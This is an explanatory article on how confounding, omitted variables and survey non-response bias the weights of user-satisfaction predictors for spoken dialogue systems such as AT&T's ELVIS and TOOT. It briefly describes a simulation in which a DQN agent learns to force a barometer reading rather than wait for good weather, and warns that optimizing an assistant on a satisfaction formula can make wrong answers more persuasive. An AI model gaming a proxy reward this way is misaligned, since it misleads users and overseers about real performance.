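# Confounding in the dialogue data behind user satisfaction predictors

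## How satisfaction predictors for spoken dialogue systems are built

A spoken dialogue system is a program that converses by voice, usually over the telephone, to help callers do things like find a train, hear their email or reach the right department. A speech recognizer turns the caller's speech into words. A rule called the dialogue policy then selects the system's next action, such as asking a question, confirming an answer or transferring the call. Developers often judge these systems by asking callers how satisfied they were, which is slow and expensive. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to avoid much of this work by collecting human ratings once, then fitting a model that predicts how people would rate further dialogues. A satisfaction predictor is a model of this kind. It estimates a caller's rating from figures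 in the call log, such as how well the recognizer performed and whether the caller got what they wanted.

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T Labs introduced *PARADISE* (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation), a framework that researchers still use to fit formulas that predict user satisfaction. PARADISE models satisfaction as a weighted sum of task success and dialogue costs. The AT&T group soon also used the fitted formula as the reward for training a dialogue policy. A formula can predict ratings well but work badly as a reward because of where its weights come from.

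### One call and its row of numbers

Walker and colleagues use a slightly changed exchange from an earlier comparison of two train timetable systems. System A confirms each item explicitly, while System B includes its check in the next question and relies on the caller to object if it is wrong. In the exchange, a caller asks System A for a train from Torino to Milano. The system asks whether the caller wants to go from Trento to Milano, and the caller says no. It asks whether the caller is leaving from Trento, and the caller says no again. It then asks for the departure city, gets "Torino", checks Torino, and checks Milano, which it had right from the start. It turns to the time of day only after this, and eventually offers a train at 8 p.m.

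The call appears in a table of sixteen callers, with satisfaction ratings made up for illustration. Three of the rows show the pattern.

| Caller | System | Satisfaction (1 to 6) | Task success (kappa) | Utterances | Repair utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the Torino call) | A | 4 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| 8 | A | 1 | 0.19 | 60 | 30 |
| 11 | B | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the caller corrected the city and gave the time of day in the same utterance, so that utterance counts as half a repair.

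Data from working systems includes more measures for each dialogue. AT&T used two such systems in its experiments: ELVIS, which read users their email over the phone, and TOOT, which looked up Amtrak train schedules. The measures below appear in nearly every equation.

| Measure | What it records | How AT&T obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition score | The recognizer's accuracy, averaged over the dialogue | Staff compared recordings with the recognizer's output |
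| Rejections | Turns on which the system's confidence was too low and it asked the user to try again | Automatic log |
| Timeouts | Prompts that play when the user stays silent too long | Automatic log |
| Barge-ins | Occasions on which the user spoke while a prompt was still playing | Staff listened to the recordings |
| Perceived task completion | The user's own yes or no | Web form after the call |
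| Actual task completion | Whether the right facts passed between user and system | Comparison of the form and the log with an answer key |
| Elapsed time and turns | The length of the call | Recording and log |

"Recognition score" means different things in different papers. Some systems log the recognizer's confidence in its output. AT&T's score measured concept accuracy, which Walker (2011) illustrates in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* with the request "Read my messages from Kim". The request contains two concepts, the command to read and the sender's name, so a system that recognizes only the command scores 0.5. The average also includes rejections. Elsewhere, a more common measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words the user spoke.

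### PARADISE step by step

Satisfaction comes from a survey. After each call to ELVIS, users answered nine questions, including whether the system was easy to understand, whether it understood them, whether they could easily find the message they wanted, whether the pace suited them, whether they knew what they could say, and whether they would use such a system regularly. Walker turned each answer into a number from 1 to 5 and added the numbers to get the rating that the formula has to predict.

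For task success, PARADISE needs a description of the task that does not depend on how the conversation went. Walker and colleagues wrote each task as a list of facts that must pass between caller and system: for the Torino call, the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. They then compared the facts at the end of each dialogue with an answer key and computed the kappa coefficient,

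κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of facts that agree with the key and P(E) is the share that would agree by chance. They estimated the chance term from the key itself, as the sum of (tᵢ/T)², with tᵢ the number of times that value i occurs in the key and T the total. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. In the train example P(E) is 0.079. System A gets 79.5% of the facts right, for a kappa of 0.777, and system B gets 59% right, for a kappa of 0.555.

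The correction matters more when chance agreement is high. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (Walker, Hindle and colleagues) reports chance agreement of 0.50 in the first ELVIS experiment, so 95% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.9. Kappa also measures only how the call ended. The Torino caller spent ten utterances on repairs but still scores a perfect 1, because every error was corrected before the call ended.

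Those repairs belong to the second group of inputs, the dialogue costs. A cost is any behaviour of the system or the user that a designer would want less of. Some costs concern efficiency, such as the number of utterances or the length of the call, and others the quality of the exchange, such as repairs, rejections and timeouts.

Seconds, turns and kappa values are on different scales, so the next step converts every measure to a z-score. It subtracts the measure's average over all dialogues and divides by the standard deviation:

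N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

The Torino call had 23 utterances. The average was 38.6 and the standard deviation was 18.9, so the call's normalized length is −0.83, meaning 0.83 standard deviations below the average.

Multiple linear regression then finds the weights in

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the i-th cost. It picks the values of α and the wᵢ for which the weighted sum comes closest, in squared error, to the users' ratings over all the dialogues. Each predictive weight is thus the change in predicted satisfaction that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in its measure, for dialogues that match on every other measure in the equation. Analysts usually drop the measures that fail a significance test and fit the rest again. The share of the variation in ratings that the finished formula accounts for is its R-squared.

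On the sixteen invented callers the result is

Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repair utterances)

with an R-squared of 0.92. For the Torino caller this works out at about 0.83 standard deviations above average satisfaction, and the caller's rating of 4 is in fact about 0.68 above. The number of utterances has gone from the equation. That does not make long calls harmless: length and repairs correlate at 0.91 in these data, so once repairs are in, length has almost nothing left to add. With a slightly different set of callers the regression could have kept length and dropped repairs.

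### The equations from AT&T's systems

The two case studies of 1998 applied this to real users. In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues fitted one equation to data from ELVIS, one to data from TOOT and one to both data sets together. Perceived completion and recognition score were significant in all three. The third predictor was elapsed time for ELVIS and the combined data, and barge-ins for TOOT. In the ELVIS equation, recognition carried more weight than completion or elapsed time. This surprised researchers in the field, who had assumed that speed and success were what callers cared about. Walker and colleagues suggested that people judge elapsed time poorly but notice the confusion that follows a misunderstanding.

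Walker reports a fuller equation, from 219 dialogues in which 73 people used ELVIS for three email tasks each:

Performance = 0.27·Completion + 0.54·Recognition score − 0.09·Barge-in rate + 0.15·Rejection rate

All four inputs are normalized, and users judge task completion themselves. Barge-ins and rejections are divided by the number of utterances in the call, because raw counts depend on the length of the task. The equation has an R-squared of 0.39. In ten-fold cross-validation, it explained 38% of the variance in the held-out dialogues, so the fit was not due to overfitting.

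Recognition has twice the weight of completion. Barge-ins have a small negative weight. Rejections, oddly, have a positive weight. If two calls match on the other three measures, the formula predicts higher satisfaction for the call in which the system more often failed to understand the user and asked again. A designer who relied on this weight to raise satisfaction would make the system reject more of what users say. The weight may be positive partly because rejections also affect the recognition score, and a regression on overlapping measures can give one of them a sign it would not have alone.

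For a later experiment with TOOT, *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* gives a formula with an R-squared of 0.55. Recognition was again the most significant contributor, followed by task success (weight 0.33) and elapsed time (weight −0.14).

### What AT&T took the weights to mean

Walker and colleagues described the weights as the "relative contribution" of each factor. They meant this statistically, as the contribution to accounting for the variance in ratings, but they also used the weights to choose between designs. From the train equation they computed a predicted performance of −0.28 for system A's way of repairing a misheard departure city and 0.45 for system B's, and concluded that a system with a choice between the two should use B's. They added that nobody needs to collect satisfaction ratings once the weights are known, though they advised caution about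 applying a formula to other systems or tasks.

In the case studies, Walker and colleagues used the equation for the combined data to predict that a better recognizer would raise performance. They proposed testing this by installing one, running the experiment again with new users, and checking whether satisfaction rose by the predicted amount. They had no better recognizer, so the prediction went untested. They also proposed using the formula as feedback for a system that learns, with each finished dialogue scored by its predicted satisfaction. *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (Walker, Fromer and Narayanan, 1998) addressed this learning problem for an email agent, and Walker trained ELVIS with the four-term equation as its reward. She describes the diagram behind PARADISE, in which task success and costs feed into satisfaction, as a "causal model of performance". The regression cannot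 establish causation, because it would return the same weights whether good recognition made callers happy or happy callers happened to be easy to recognize.

### The method in 2026

Researchers still build predictors this way, now for assistants that run on large language models. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, asked programmers to work with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and judge whether a medical-records program met requirements from a US health-privacy law. The dialogues were typed, but the analysis is PARADISE. The study began with 21 candidate predictors on 32 dialogues and removed the least significant one at a time until three remained:

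Satisfaction = −0.583·N(mean words per response) − 0.485·N(given-data turns) + 0.422·N(proactive turns)

In given-data turns the assistant supplies information, and in proactive turns it takes the initiative. Task success dropped out at the last step (p = 0.134), and the researchers conclude that whether the assistant was right did not predict satisfaction. With 32 dialogues, a modest effect could easily miss significance, but their other results support the same conclusion. Participants' average agreement with the assistant's claims about where the code met a requirement was 3.34 out of 4, while those claims scored an F1 of 0.203 against the experts' answers (F1 combines the share of answers that are right with the share of right answers that appear, and 1 is perfect).

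The researchers interpreted the second weight as evidence that giving users too much information at once hurts satisfaction. But the number of given-data turns correlates at 0.98 with the total number of turns, which they had removed from the list because of that correlation. The weight could equally reflect dialogue length, and a dialogue may be long because it involved a hard requirement. The researchers also warn against training an assistant on the formula, which they say would make wrong answers more convincing but no more accurate.

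In *Interpretable Satisfaction Modeling in Sales Dialogues*, Krawczyk, Kasicka and colleagues (2026) also replaced the users with a language model. One model played a telecom sales agent and another played the customers in 5,200 typed conversations. A third, Qwen-14B, gave each conversation a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. The researchers predicted those scores from measures such as the share of offers that ended in acceptance. Their predictor was a set of decision trees with 91 inputs, so it has no simple list of weights. It reached an R-squared of 0.87 against Qwen's scores and 0.78 against the average score from three human raters on 104 of the dialogues.

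The high figures mean that the predictor reproduces the ratings well. The researchers use it to draw advice for sales strategy, including that agents should persist after a refusal, because satisfaction was higher when agents kept making offers. That pattern would also appear if some simulated customers were more willing to buy from the start, and this willingness both gave the agent more openings for a second offer and left those customers more satisfied.

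### Confounders, mediators and interventions

A diagram of a single phone call is enough to introduce the terms statisticians use for this difficulty. Each arrow in the diagram points from a cause to its effect.

```
dialogue policy ---> recognition score ---> task completion ---> satisfaction
                         ^       |                                  ^     ^
                         |       +----------------------------------+     |
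                         +------------- caller's experience --------------+
```

The caller's experience with the system is a confounder, meaning that it affects both a logged measure and satisfaction. Suppose that people who have used the system before speak in the short phrases it is designed to handle, and that they also rate it higher because nothing about it surprises them. Recognition scores and ratings would then be correlated across callers even if recognition errors had no effect on satisfaction.

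Task difficulty can do the same. Litman, Pan and Walker (1998), in *Evaluating Response Strategies in a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue Agent*, had twelve people each carry out the same four tasks with one of two versions of TOOT, giving 48 dialogues. Satisfaction, elapsed time and the number of turns all differed significantly between tasks. None of the measures differed significantly between the two versions overall. A regression of satisfaction on elapsed time in such data will reflect task difficulty as well as any harm done by waiting.

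Task completion is a mediator, meaning that speech recognition affects satisfaction partly through it. If the system mishears a city, the caller may not find a train, and that failure lowers the rating. Recognition also affects satisfaction directly, since repeating oneself is tiresome even when the call succeeds. In an equation that contains both recognition and completion, the completion term captures the part of recognition's effect that runs through completion.

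An intervention is a deliberate change to the system that sets or shifts a measure, such as installing a better recognizer or rewriting the prompts. It differs from observing that a measure is high. The causal effect of recognition on satisfaction is the change in expected satisfaction from changing recognition while the other causes of satisfaction, such as the caller's experience, stay the same.

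In the first ELVIS experiment, Walker and colleagues intervened on the policy. They randomly assigned six users to a version that led them through the call with narrow questions and six to a version that let them say what they wanted, so the users' experience could not influence which policy they got. The policy caused a large, statistically significant difference in the average recognition score, which was 0.90 with the narrow questions and 0.72 without. Total satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups. Twelve users are too few to show that there was no difference, and users of the freer version also needed only about 15 turns per call instead of 22, which may have made up for some of the errors. Still, anyone who predicted the change in satisfaction only by multiplying the gain in recognition by its weight would have expected a clear rise.

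For every formula of this kind, it is an open question whether a weight that predicts satisfaction also predicts how a new policy would affect it. For the 0.54 weight on recognition, the answer depends on how much of the weight reflects recognition's effect on satisfaction and how much reflects differences between callers that influence both.

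## Why a weight that predicts satisfaction can misstate the effect of a change

Suppose a developer has the four-term ELVIS equation and a new policy that raises the average recognition score by one standard deviation, with the other three measures unchanged. The equation predicts that satisfaction will rise by 0.54. That prediction will be wrong if three things are true:

1. The log records calls that the old policy handled.
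2. Some causes of the logged measures also affect satisfaction by another route.
3. The new policy changes the measures but not those causes.

The regression's weight on recognition score comes from comparing calls in the log. If the calls with high scores tended to come from experienced callers on quiet lines, the weight includes part of the effect of experience and quiet as well as the effect of good recognition. The new policy improves only recognition, so the old weight would misstate its effect on satisfaction.

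Shared causes are easy to find in telephone systems. Noise on the line makes the recognizer mishear the caller and makes the prompts harder to hear. Walker and colleagues said background noise may be relevant to performance, but the equations they fitted for ELVIS and TOOT have no term for it.

*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) gives some idea of how much this can matter. It uses conversation logs from 4,861 volunteer counsellors at a crisis helpline, who answer text messages from people in distress. The helpline can select and train its counsellors, but it cannot choose who writes to it. Conversations that texters rated as helpful contained more positive language from the counsellor, which might suggest giving more conversations to upbeat counsellors. But a counsellor may also say more positive things to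 a congenial texter, who is easier to help. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared counsellors within the same shift, where the helpline assigns texters at random, and measured each counsellor's language and results on separate conversations. Most of the apparent benefit of positive language disappeared. Some correlations held up better. For example, counsellors who tended to write longer messages still got better ratings. These were people typing to people, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about a phone system, but its developer also cannot choose who calls.

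The claim that a new policy does not change the shared causes is safest over a short period. Over several months, a better system may bring people back more often, which would make its callers more experienced. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, discuss a similar problem in search advertising, where the ads on one page affect what the user does on later visits. They treat each page as separate from the next, call this an isolation assumption, and advise scrutinizing it constantly.

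### Observing a score and setting it

A low barometer reading predicts rain because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses this example to distinguish the probability of rain when someone observes a low reading from the probability when someone sets the reading low. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation marks the second case with "do".

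Let A be the recognition score and S satisfaction. E[S | A = a] is the average satisfaction of callers whose score turned out to be a. E[S | do(A = a)] is what average satisfaction would be if every caller's score were set to a, regardless of their experience or line noise. In a causal diagram, setting a variable deletes all the arrows into it, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Experience still affects satisfaction but no longer affects the recognition score, so a high score is no longer a sign of an experienced caller.

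*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes a small simulation in which a learning program can mistake a predictor for a cause. A dog wants to go out without its coat if the weather will be sunny. It can read a barometer but cannot see the air pressure, and the barometer has a button that forces the reading to high. Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, which learn from rewards by trial and error. In all ten runs, DQN learned to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, earning an average reward of 2.05. A2C learned in all ten runs to wait for a high reading and earned an average of 4.15. Ashton suggests that DQN failed because it learned from a store of past experience that mixed real high readings with forced ones. A2C learned only from the policy it was currently following.

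A developer can change a dialogue system's policy but cannot directly set its recognition score, and a policy affects many things at once. Asking narrower questions, for example, may raise the score a lot for some callers and hardly at all for others, and it usually adds turns. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that assigning a policy does not fix the conversation, even in a randomized experiment, because people reply differently to the same opening message and the policy then responds to those replies. The developer therefore also needs to know the expected satisfaction under the new policy, E_new[S], which depends on everything the new policy changes, so the causal effect of recognition is only one part of it.

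### The omitted-variable formula

The size of the error in a weight follows from a short calculation. Let U be the caller's experience, and suppose that satisfaction really arises as

S = βA + γU + ε

Here β is the causal effect of the recognition score, γ is the effect of experience, and ε stands for everything else, which is uncorrelated with both. The log has no column for experience, so the analyst regresses S on A alone. The slope that fits best in squared error is

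w = Cov(A, S) / Var(A)

Substituting the expression for S into the covariance gives

Cov(A, S) = β·Var(A) + γ·Cov(A, U) + Cov(A, ε)

The last term is zero. Dividing the rest by Var(A) gives

w = β + γ·Cov(A, U) / Var(A)

The ratio at the end is the slope from a regression of U on A, which is the average difference in experience between callers whose recognition scores differ by one unit. The predictive weight is therefore the causal effect plus the effect of whatever extra experience tends to come with a higher score.

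Statisticians call this Cochran's formula, and economists call the added term omitted-variable bias. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the formula by linear algebra, so it holds in any data set. The causal assumption is in the equation for S, which treats β as the effect of changing A. If the regression includes other measures, the ratio becomes the coefficient on A in a regression of U on A and those measures.

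Researchers often use the formula informally to "sign the bias" (judge whether it is positive or negative), as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes. Experience probably raises both recognition and satisfaction, so leaving it out makes the recognition weight too large. Line noise lowers both, so leaving it out also makes the weight too large, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. If experienced callers instead expect more and rate more harshly, γ is negative and the weight is too small. If γ is negative enough, the weight could even have the wrong sign.

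The obvious remedy is to record the confounders and include them in the equation. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023), a study of how people use a voice assistant after helpful and unhelpful answers, recorded the word error rate, the type of device, the kind of request and how active each user had been beforehand. Its estimates still depended on the assumption that no other confounder existed. A more flexible model also requires this assumption. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory of omitted-variable bias to effects estimated with machine learning, so a predictor made of decision trees, such as the one for telecom sales conversations, can have the same problem as a weighted sum.

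### A worked example

The following numbers are made up, with every variable in standard deviations from its average. Experience raises the recognition score by 0.6 for each unit, so Cov(A, U) is 0.6 and Var(A) is 1. T is the number of turns, which is independent of both A and U. Satisfaction is

S = 0.2A + 0.5U − 0.3T + noise

A regression without U gives the recognition score a weight of

w = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 / 1 = 0.5

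The weight on recognition is two and a half times its causal effect. The weight on turns is correct at −0.3 because turns are unrelated to experience. The inflated weight would look plausible to researchers in the field because it lies between the 0.54 from ELVIS and the 0.45 that *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* gives for recognition in TOOT.

Suppose a developer is considering a policy that asks narrower questions and raises both the recognition score and the number of turns by 1. The narrow-question version of ELVIS involved a similar trade-off.

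| Change | Predicted by the fitted equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| A rises by 1, T unchanged | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| T rises by 1, A unchanged | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Both rise by 1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The developer expects satisfaction to rise by 0.2, but it falls by 0.1. Measured from the old average, for calls of average length, E[S | A = 1] is 0.5 and E[S | do(A = 1)] is 0.2, while expected satisfaction under the new policy is −0.1.

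The inflated weight does the most harm when a policy improves one measure at the expense of another. If two policies differ only in recognition, the equation still ranks them correctly, because 0.5 and 0.2 are both positive. But if a policy also adds turns, the equation predicts higher satisfaction whenever the recognition score rises by more than 0.6 for each unit of extra turns, while satisfaction actually rises only if the score rises by more than 1.5. For any policy between those two figures, the equation predicts an improvement when callers would be less satisfied.

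Experience can cause this without dominating the data. It accounts for 36% of the variance in recognition scores here. If the noise has a variance of 0.5, which brings the variance of satisfaction to 1, experience also accounts for about 24% of the variation in satisfaction that A and T leave unexplained. Researchers can use shares like these in a method from Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) to work out how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a result.

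### Why the same callers do not cancel the error

One might object that the old and new policies serve the same callers. Experience would then affect satisfaction equally under both, so its effect should cancel out when a developer compares them.

If the average of U is the same under both policies, it drops out, and the actual change in satisfaction is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.1. The fitted equation has no U term and multiplies the change in A by 0.5. Of that weight, 0.3 came from differences in experience between callers in the old log, where callers whose scores were one unit higher had on average 0.6 units more experience. When the new policy raises a caller's score by one unit, the caller's experience does not change.

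A medical example that Bottou and colleagues retell shows the same thing with real counts. Treatment succeeded for 78% of 350 patients who had open surgery for kidney stones and 83% of 350 patients who had a less invasive procedure. But doctors had chosen the less invasive procedure more often for small stones, which are easier to treat. Surgery had a higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). If those rates held for all 700 patients, surgery would succeed for about 83% of them and the less invasive procedure for about 78%, which reverses the original ranking.

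The objection does hold for a developer who randomly assigns callers to the two policies and compares their ratings directly, because that comparison uses no weights from the old log.

### Why a better fit or more data does not help

Deriu and colleagues list three aims for models of user satisfaction: to measure how a system's properties affect satisfaction, to automate evaluation, and to compare dialogue strategies. A high R-squared is useful for automating evaluation as long as the system stays the same, but it does not show whether the weights are causal effects.

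In the worked example, the fitted equation has an R-squared of 0.34. An equation with the true causal effects, 0.2 for recognition and −0.3 for turns, would have an R-squared of only 0.25 on the same calls. The inflated weight on recognition improves prediction because a high recognition score suggests that the caller is experienced, and experienced callers are more satisfied. An analyst who chose between the two equations by their fit would pick the one that gives the wrong effect for the new policy. Stronger confounding can improve the fit further. If the effect of experience were 0.8 instead of 0.5, and noise were reduced to keep the variance of satisfaction at 1, R-squared would rise to 0.55 and the weight on recognition to 0.68, while the causal effect of recognition would still be 0.2.

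Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, describes prediction and causal explanation as different goals that call for different choices throughout an analysis. Someone who wants good predictions can accept a biased model if it varies less from sample to sample, and a model that leaves out a real cause sometimes predicts better than the correct one. Analysts who use PARADISE drop measures that are not significant, which is reasonable for prediction but turns those measures into omitted variables. In the invented train data, the weight on repairs would include much of any separate effect of call length.

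Bottou and colleagues describe a case in which a more accurate predictor could make a working system worse. Microsoft's search engine Bing estimates how likely users are to click each ad and uses the estimates to decide where ads go. The researchers considered whether the estimate for the second ad in the main column should take account of the estimate for the top ad. They compared two groups of 2,000 result pages. Users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the top ad had a high estimate and on 6.2% of pages where it had a low one. But when the researchers split the pages by the second ad's own estimate, users in both halves clicked the second ad less often when the top ad had a high estimate. The likely reason for the overall pattern is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad. A model with the extra input would probably predict clicks more accurately, but it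 would also give lower estimates to second ads on commercial searches and so move more of them to the sidebar. Bottou and colleagues expected a net loss of clicks and money. They did not test the change, and none of the three differences is large enough to rule out chance with so few pages, so the example shows only how such a loss could happen.

Collecting more calls makes the estimated weight more precise but doesn't remove the bias from confounding. With 219 dialogues, as in the ELVIS equation, the 95% confidence interval for the recognition weight in the worked example would run from about 0.39 to 0.61. With 21,900 dialogues, it would run from about 0.49 to 0.51. Both intervals exclude the causal effect of 0.2. Cross-validation doesn't reveal the bias either, because the held-out calls come from the same policy and the same kinds of callers as the calls used to fit the equation.

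No amount of such data could reveal the mistake. In another system, satisfaction might be 0.5A − 0.3T + noise, with no direct effect of experience. If all the variables are normally distributed, that system's log can have exactly the same pattern of recognition scores, turns and ratings as the first system's. The new policy would raise satisfaction by 0.2 in one system and lower it by 0.1 in the other. To tell which system they have, the developer needs an experiment or some knowledge from outside the log. Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that every causal inference depends on assumptions of this sort.

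### Callers who skip the survey

The regression can use only the calls that have a rating. Unlike a researcher running an experiment, the operator of a public phone line cannot count on callers to fill in a survey. Those who hang up in frustration or do not care about the result may never rate the call, so the weights describe only the callers who did.

This can distort a weight even when no confounder exists among callers as a whole. Suppose 400 people call a system, 100 of each kind in the table below, so that patience is unrelated to recognition.

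| Recognition | Caller | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Answers the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Patient | 5 | Yes |
| Good | Impatient | 4 | Yes |
| Poor | Patient | 4 | Yes |
| Poor | Impatient | 3 | No, hangs up |

Among all 400 callers, good recognition raises average satisfaction by one point, from 3.5 to 4.5. Among the 300 who answer the survey, it seems to raise the average by only half a point, from 4 to 4.5. The survey misses the impatient callers who had poor recognition, so only patient callers rate calls with poor recognition. A developer who relied on the survey would underestimate the benefit of a better recognizer. If indifferent callers skip the survey instead, the error may go the other way, because the people who answer may mind recognition errors more than most. A weight fitted to their ratings would then be too large for callers as a whole.

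On the crisis helpline, texters rated only 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the people who respond may be a biased sample. They found almost no correlation (0.02) between how often counsellors were rated and how good their ratings were. This gives some reassurance about comparisons between counsellors, but it does not show what the texters who skipped the survey thought. If every counsellor had about the same share of dissatisfied texters, and those texters usually skipped the survey, the correlation could be near zero and the ratings would still be too favourable.

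Some developers fill in the missing ratings with a model. The system in *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020) uses a person's own feedback when there is any. Otherwise it uses a model trained to predict feedback, if that model's confidence is high. The model learned from people who gave feedback, so its predictions for everyone else rely on silent users reacting the same way. When its confidence is low, the system uses another model, trained on human annotators' judgments across all types of interaction. Annotators can judge a call even if the user hung up, but they are estimating someone else's satisfaction.

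## Recognition scores and barge-ins reflect the caller as well as the system

In the worked example, experience inflated the weight on recognition because it improved recognition and also raised satisfaction in another way. If practised callers were happier only because the system understood them better, an analyst could leave experience out of the regression and still get the right weight. Researchers have often shown that a recognizer works better for some callers than for others, but evidence that the same traits also affect satisfaction in other ways is much harder to find.

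### Practised callers are easier to recognize

In *Learning to Speak to a Spoken Language System*, Levow followed eighteen regular users over several months as they used a prototype telephone system for email, calendars, weather and stock quotes. Fourteen had never used it before, and four were among its developers. Levow also had recordings of guests who tried a public demonstration once.

| Users | Recognition errors | Utterances outside the system's vocabulary or grammar |
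|---|---|---|
| One-time guests | 41% | 20% |
| Novices | 24.86% | 7.39% |
| Developers | 10.75% | 0.76% |

A comparison with four developers is a poor way to measure the effect of practice, because they knew how the system worked and may have tested it on their own voices. The novices' progress is better evidence, because each novice kept the same accent throughout. They had significantly fewer errors after their first hundred utterances, mainly because they stopped saying things that the grammar did not cover. The grammar included "go to message five hundred eighty six", for example, but when a user said "five eight six" the recognizer produced "fifty six". Users also tried "cancel" throughout the system, although it worked only for stopping an email. When Levow left out these errors, the improvement over time was no longer significant, and the novices still had an error rate of 18.25%,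 compared with 10.25% for the developers. Many of the remaining errors came from speaking too soon, speaking too slowly or pausing for too long. Levow thinks timing of this kind is harder to learn than vocabulary.

A recognition score can rise without the caller being better served. As the novices learned, the number of different words they used per hundred fell from about 54 to 35, while the developers used about 50. Levow interprets this as people settling on a small set of words they trusted. Some may have improved their scores by giving up on requests that had failed before.

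Errors also came in runs. In the same trial, the chance of an error was 18% after a correct utterance and 44% after an error (Levow's slide *System Data Overview*). Differences between callers would explain some of this clustering, because a caller with an unusual voice has many errors in a row. But if each caller had a constant error rate, explaining all of it would require a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points between callers, and the gap between novices and developers was only 14 points. Some errors probably lead to others, perhaps because people speak differently when they have to repeat themselves. Two calls by the same person to the same system can therefore end with very different average scores.

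Levow's study has no satisfaction ratings. Kamm, Litman and Walker (1998) came closer to the question in *From Novice to Expert* by giving some new users a tutorial, which changed what they knew about the system but not their voices, their telephones or the recognizer. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that a web tutorial can improve people's perception of a system, so knowing the system probably raises satisfaction. But this effect may come entirely from better recognition, since people who have learned what to say are also easier to recognize. Testing whether knowledge has a separate effect would require giving trained and untrained callers the same recognition errors, for example by inserting errors on purpose.

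It is also unclear how long users take to gain experience. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011) cites the tutorial experiment for the finding that novices perform about as well as experts after two tasks. But Levow's novices still had far more recognition errors than the developers after several hundred utterances. Both findings can be true, since people may quickly learn how to get a task done while the recognizer keeps misrecognizing their speech.

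The same 2011 paper suggests that experience does more than add a constant to everyone's results. It describes NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, whose developers collected dialogues with one policy and used them to learn a new one. Each user had six tasks. On tasks three to six, the learned policy raised the share of completed dialogues from 46% to 69%. On tasks one and two, the original policy did better. The researchers believe that the learned policy was slightly optimized for experts, because most of its training dialogues came from people who had already used the system at least twice. They advise retraining it if most callers are new. The first two tasks may themselves have differed from the others, so experience is only the most likely explanation. If it is correct, which policy is better depends on who is calling, and a single weight for all callers cannot represent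 that.

Experience is also partly within the developer's control. In *Targeted Help for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Hockey, Lemon and colleagues randomly assigned twenty people with no experience of such systems to two versions of a program for directing a simulated helicopter. When one version could not process an utterance, it displayed only "not recognized". The other explained what it had heard, what the problem was and what to try instead. For example, if someone said "fly between the hospital and the school", it would suggest "fly to the hospital".

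On the first task, 11% of the people with this help gave up, compared with 45% of those without it. Leaving out two people who gave up on every task lowers the second figure to 27%. Among people who said they had finished, those with help took an average of 290 seconds and those without took 441, though with so few people this difference was only marginally significant. The advantage was larger on the first task than on the last, as expected if the messages taught people things they would otherwise have picked up on their own.

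A policy that teaches callers therefore changes part of what an analyst would call experience, unlike the new policy in the worked example. It might produce some of the satisfaction that comes with experience, but not all of it, because telling people what to say in a help message does not make them frequent users, with whatever expectations frequent users have.

### Better recognition with lower ratings

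Experienced callers may also be harder to please. The evidence comes from the Communicator programme, in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded research groups to build telephone systems for planning trips. Sanders and Le (2004), in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, compared two rounds of calls to eight of these systems. The 2000 round had 533 calls from 81 people, and the 2001 round had just over 1,200 calls from about 290 people. After each call, people said how far they agreed with five statements. Sanders and Le measured satisfaction by how far callers agreed that they would like to use the system regularly.

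The research groups worked hard on their systems in the ten months between the rounds. The median word error rate fell from 24.0% to 17.3%, and the share of completed tasks rose, but satisfaction did not improve. Among calls with a word error rate of up to 30%, people in 2001 were significantly less keen to use the systems regularly than people in 2000. Above that rate, the two years were about equal.

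The callers were different, however. For 2001 the organizers recruited frequent travellers, who could compare the systems with how they already booked flights. Each called the same system repeatedly, while in 2000 every call was the person's first to that system. Frequent travellers may have had higher standards, and the novelty may have worn off by the third or fourth call. Practice could also explain some of the fall in word error rate, if these callers learned as Levow's novices did. The comparison does not separate these effects from the research groups' work.

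Sanders and Le kept the data from the two years separate because they differed in important respects. The 2001 calls had fewer errors but lower ratings, so fitting one equation to both rounds would have made the weight on recognition too small.

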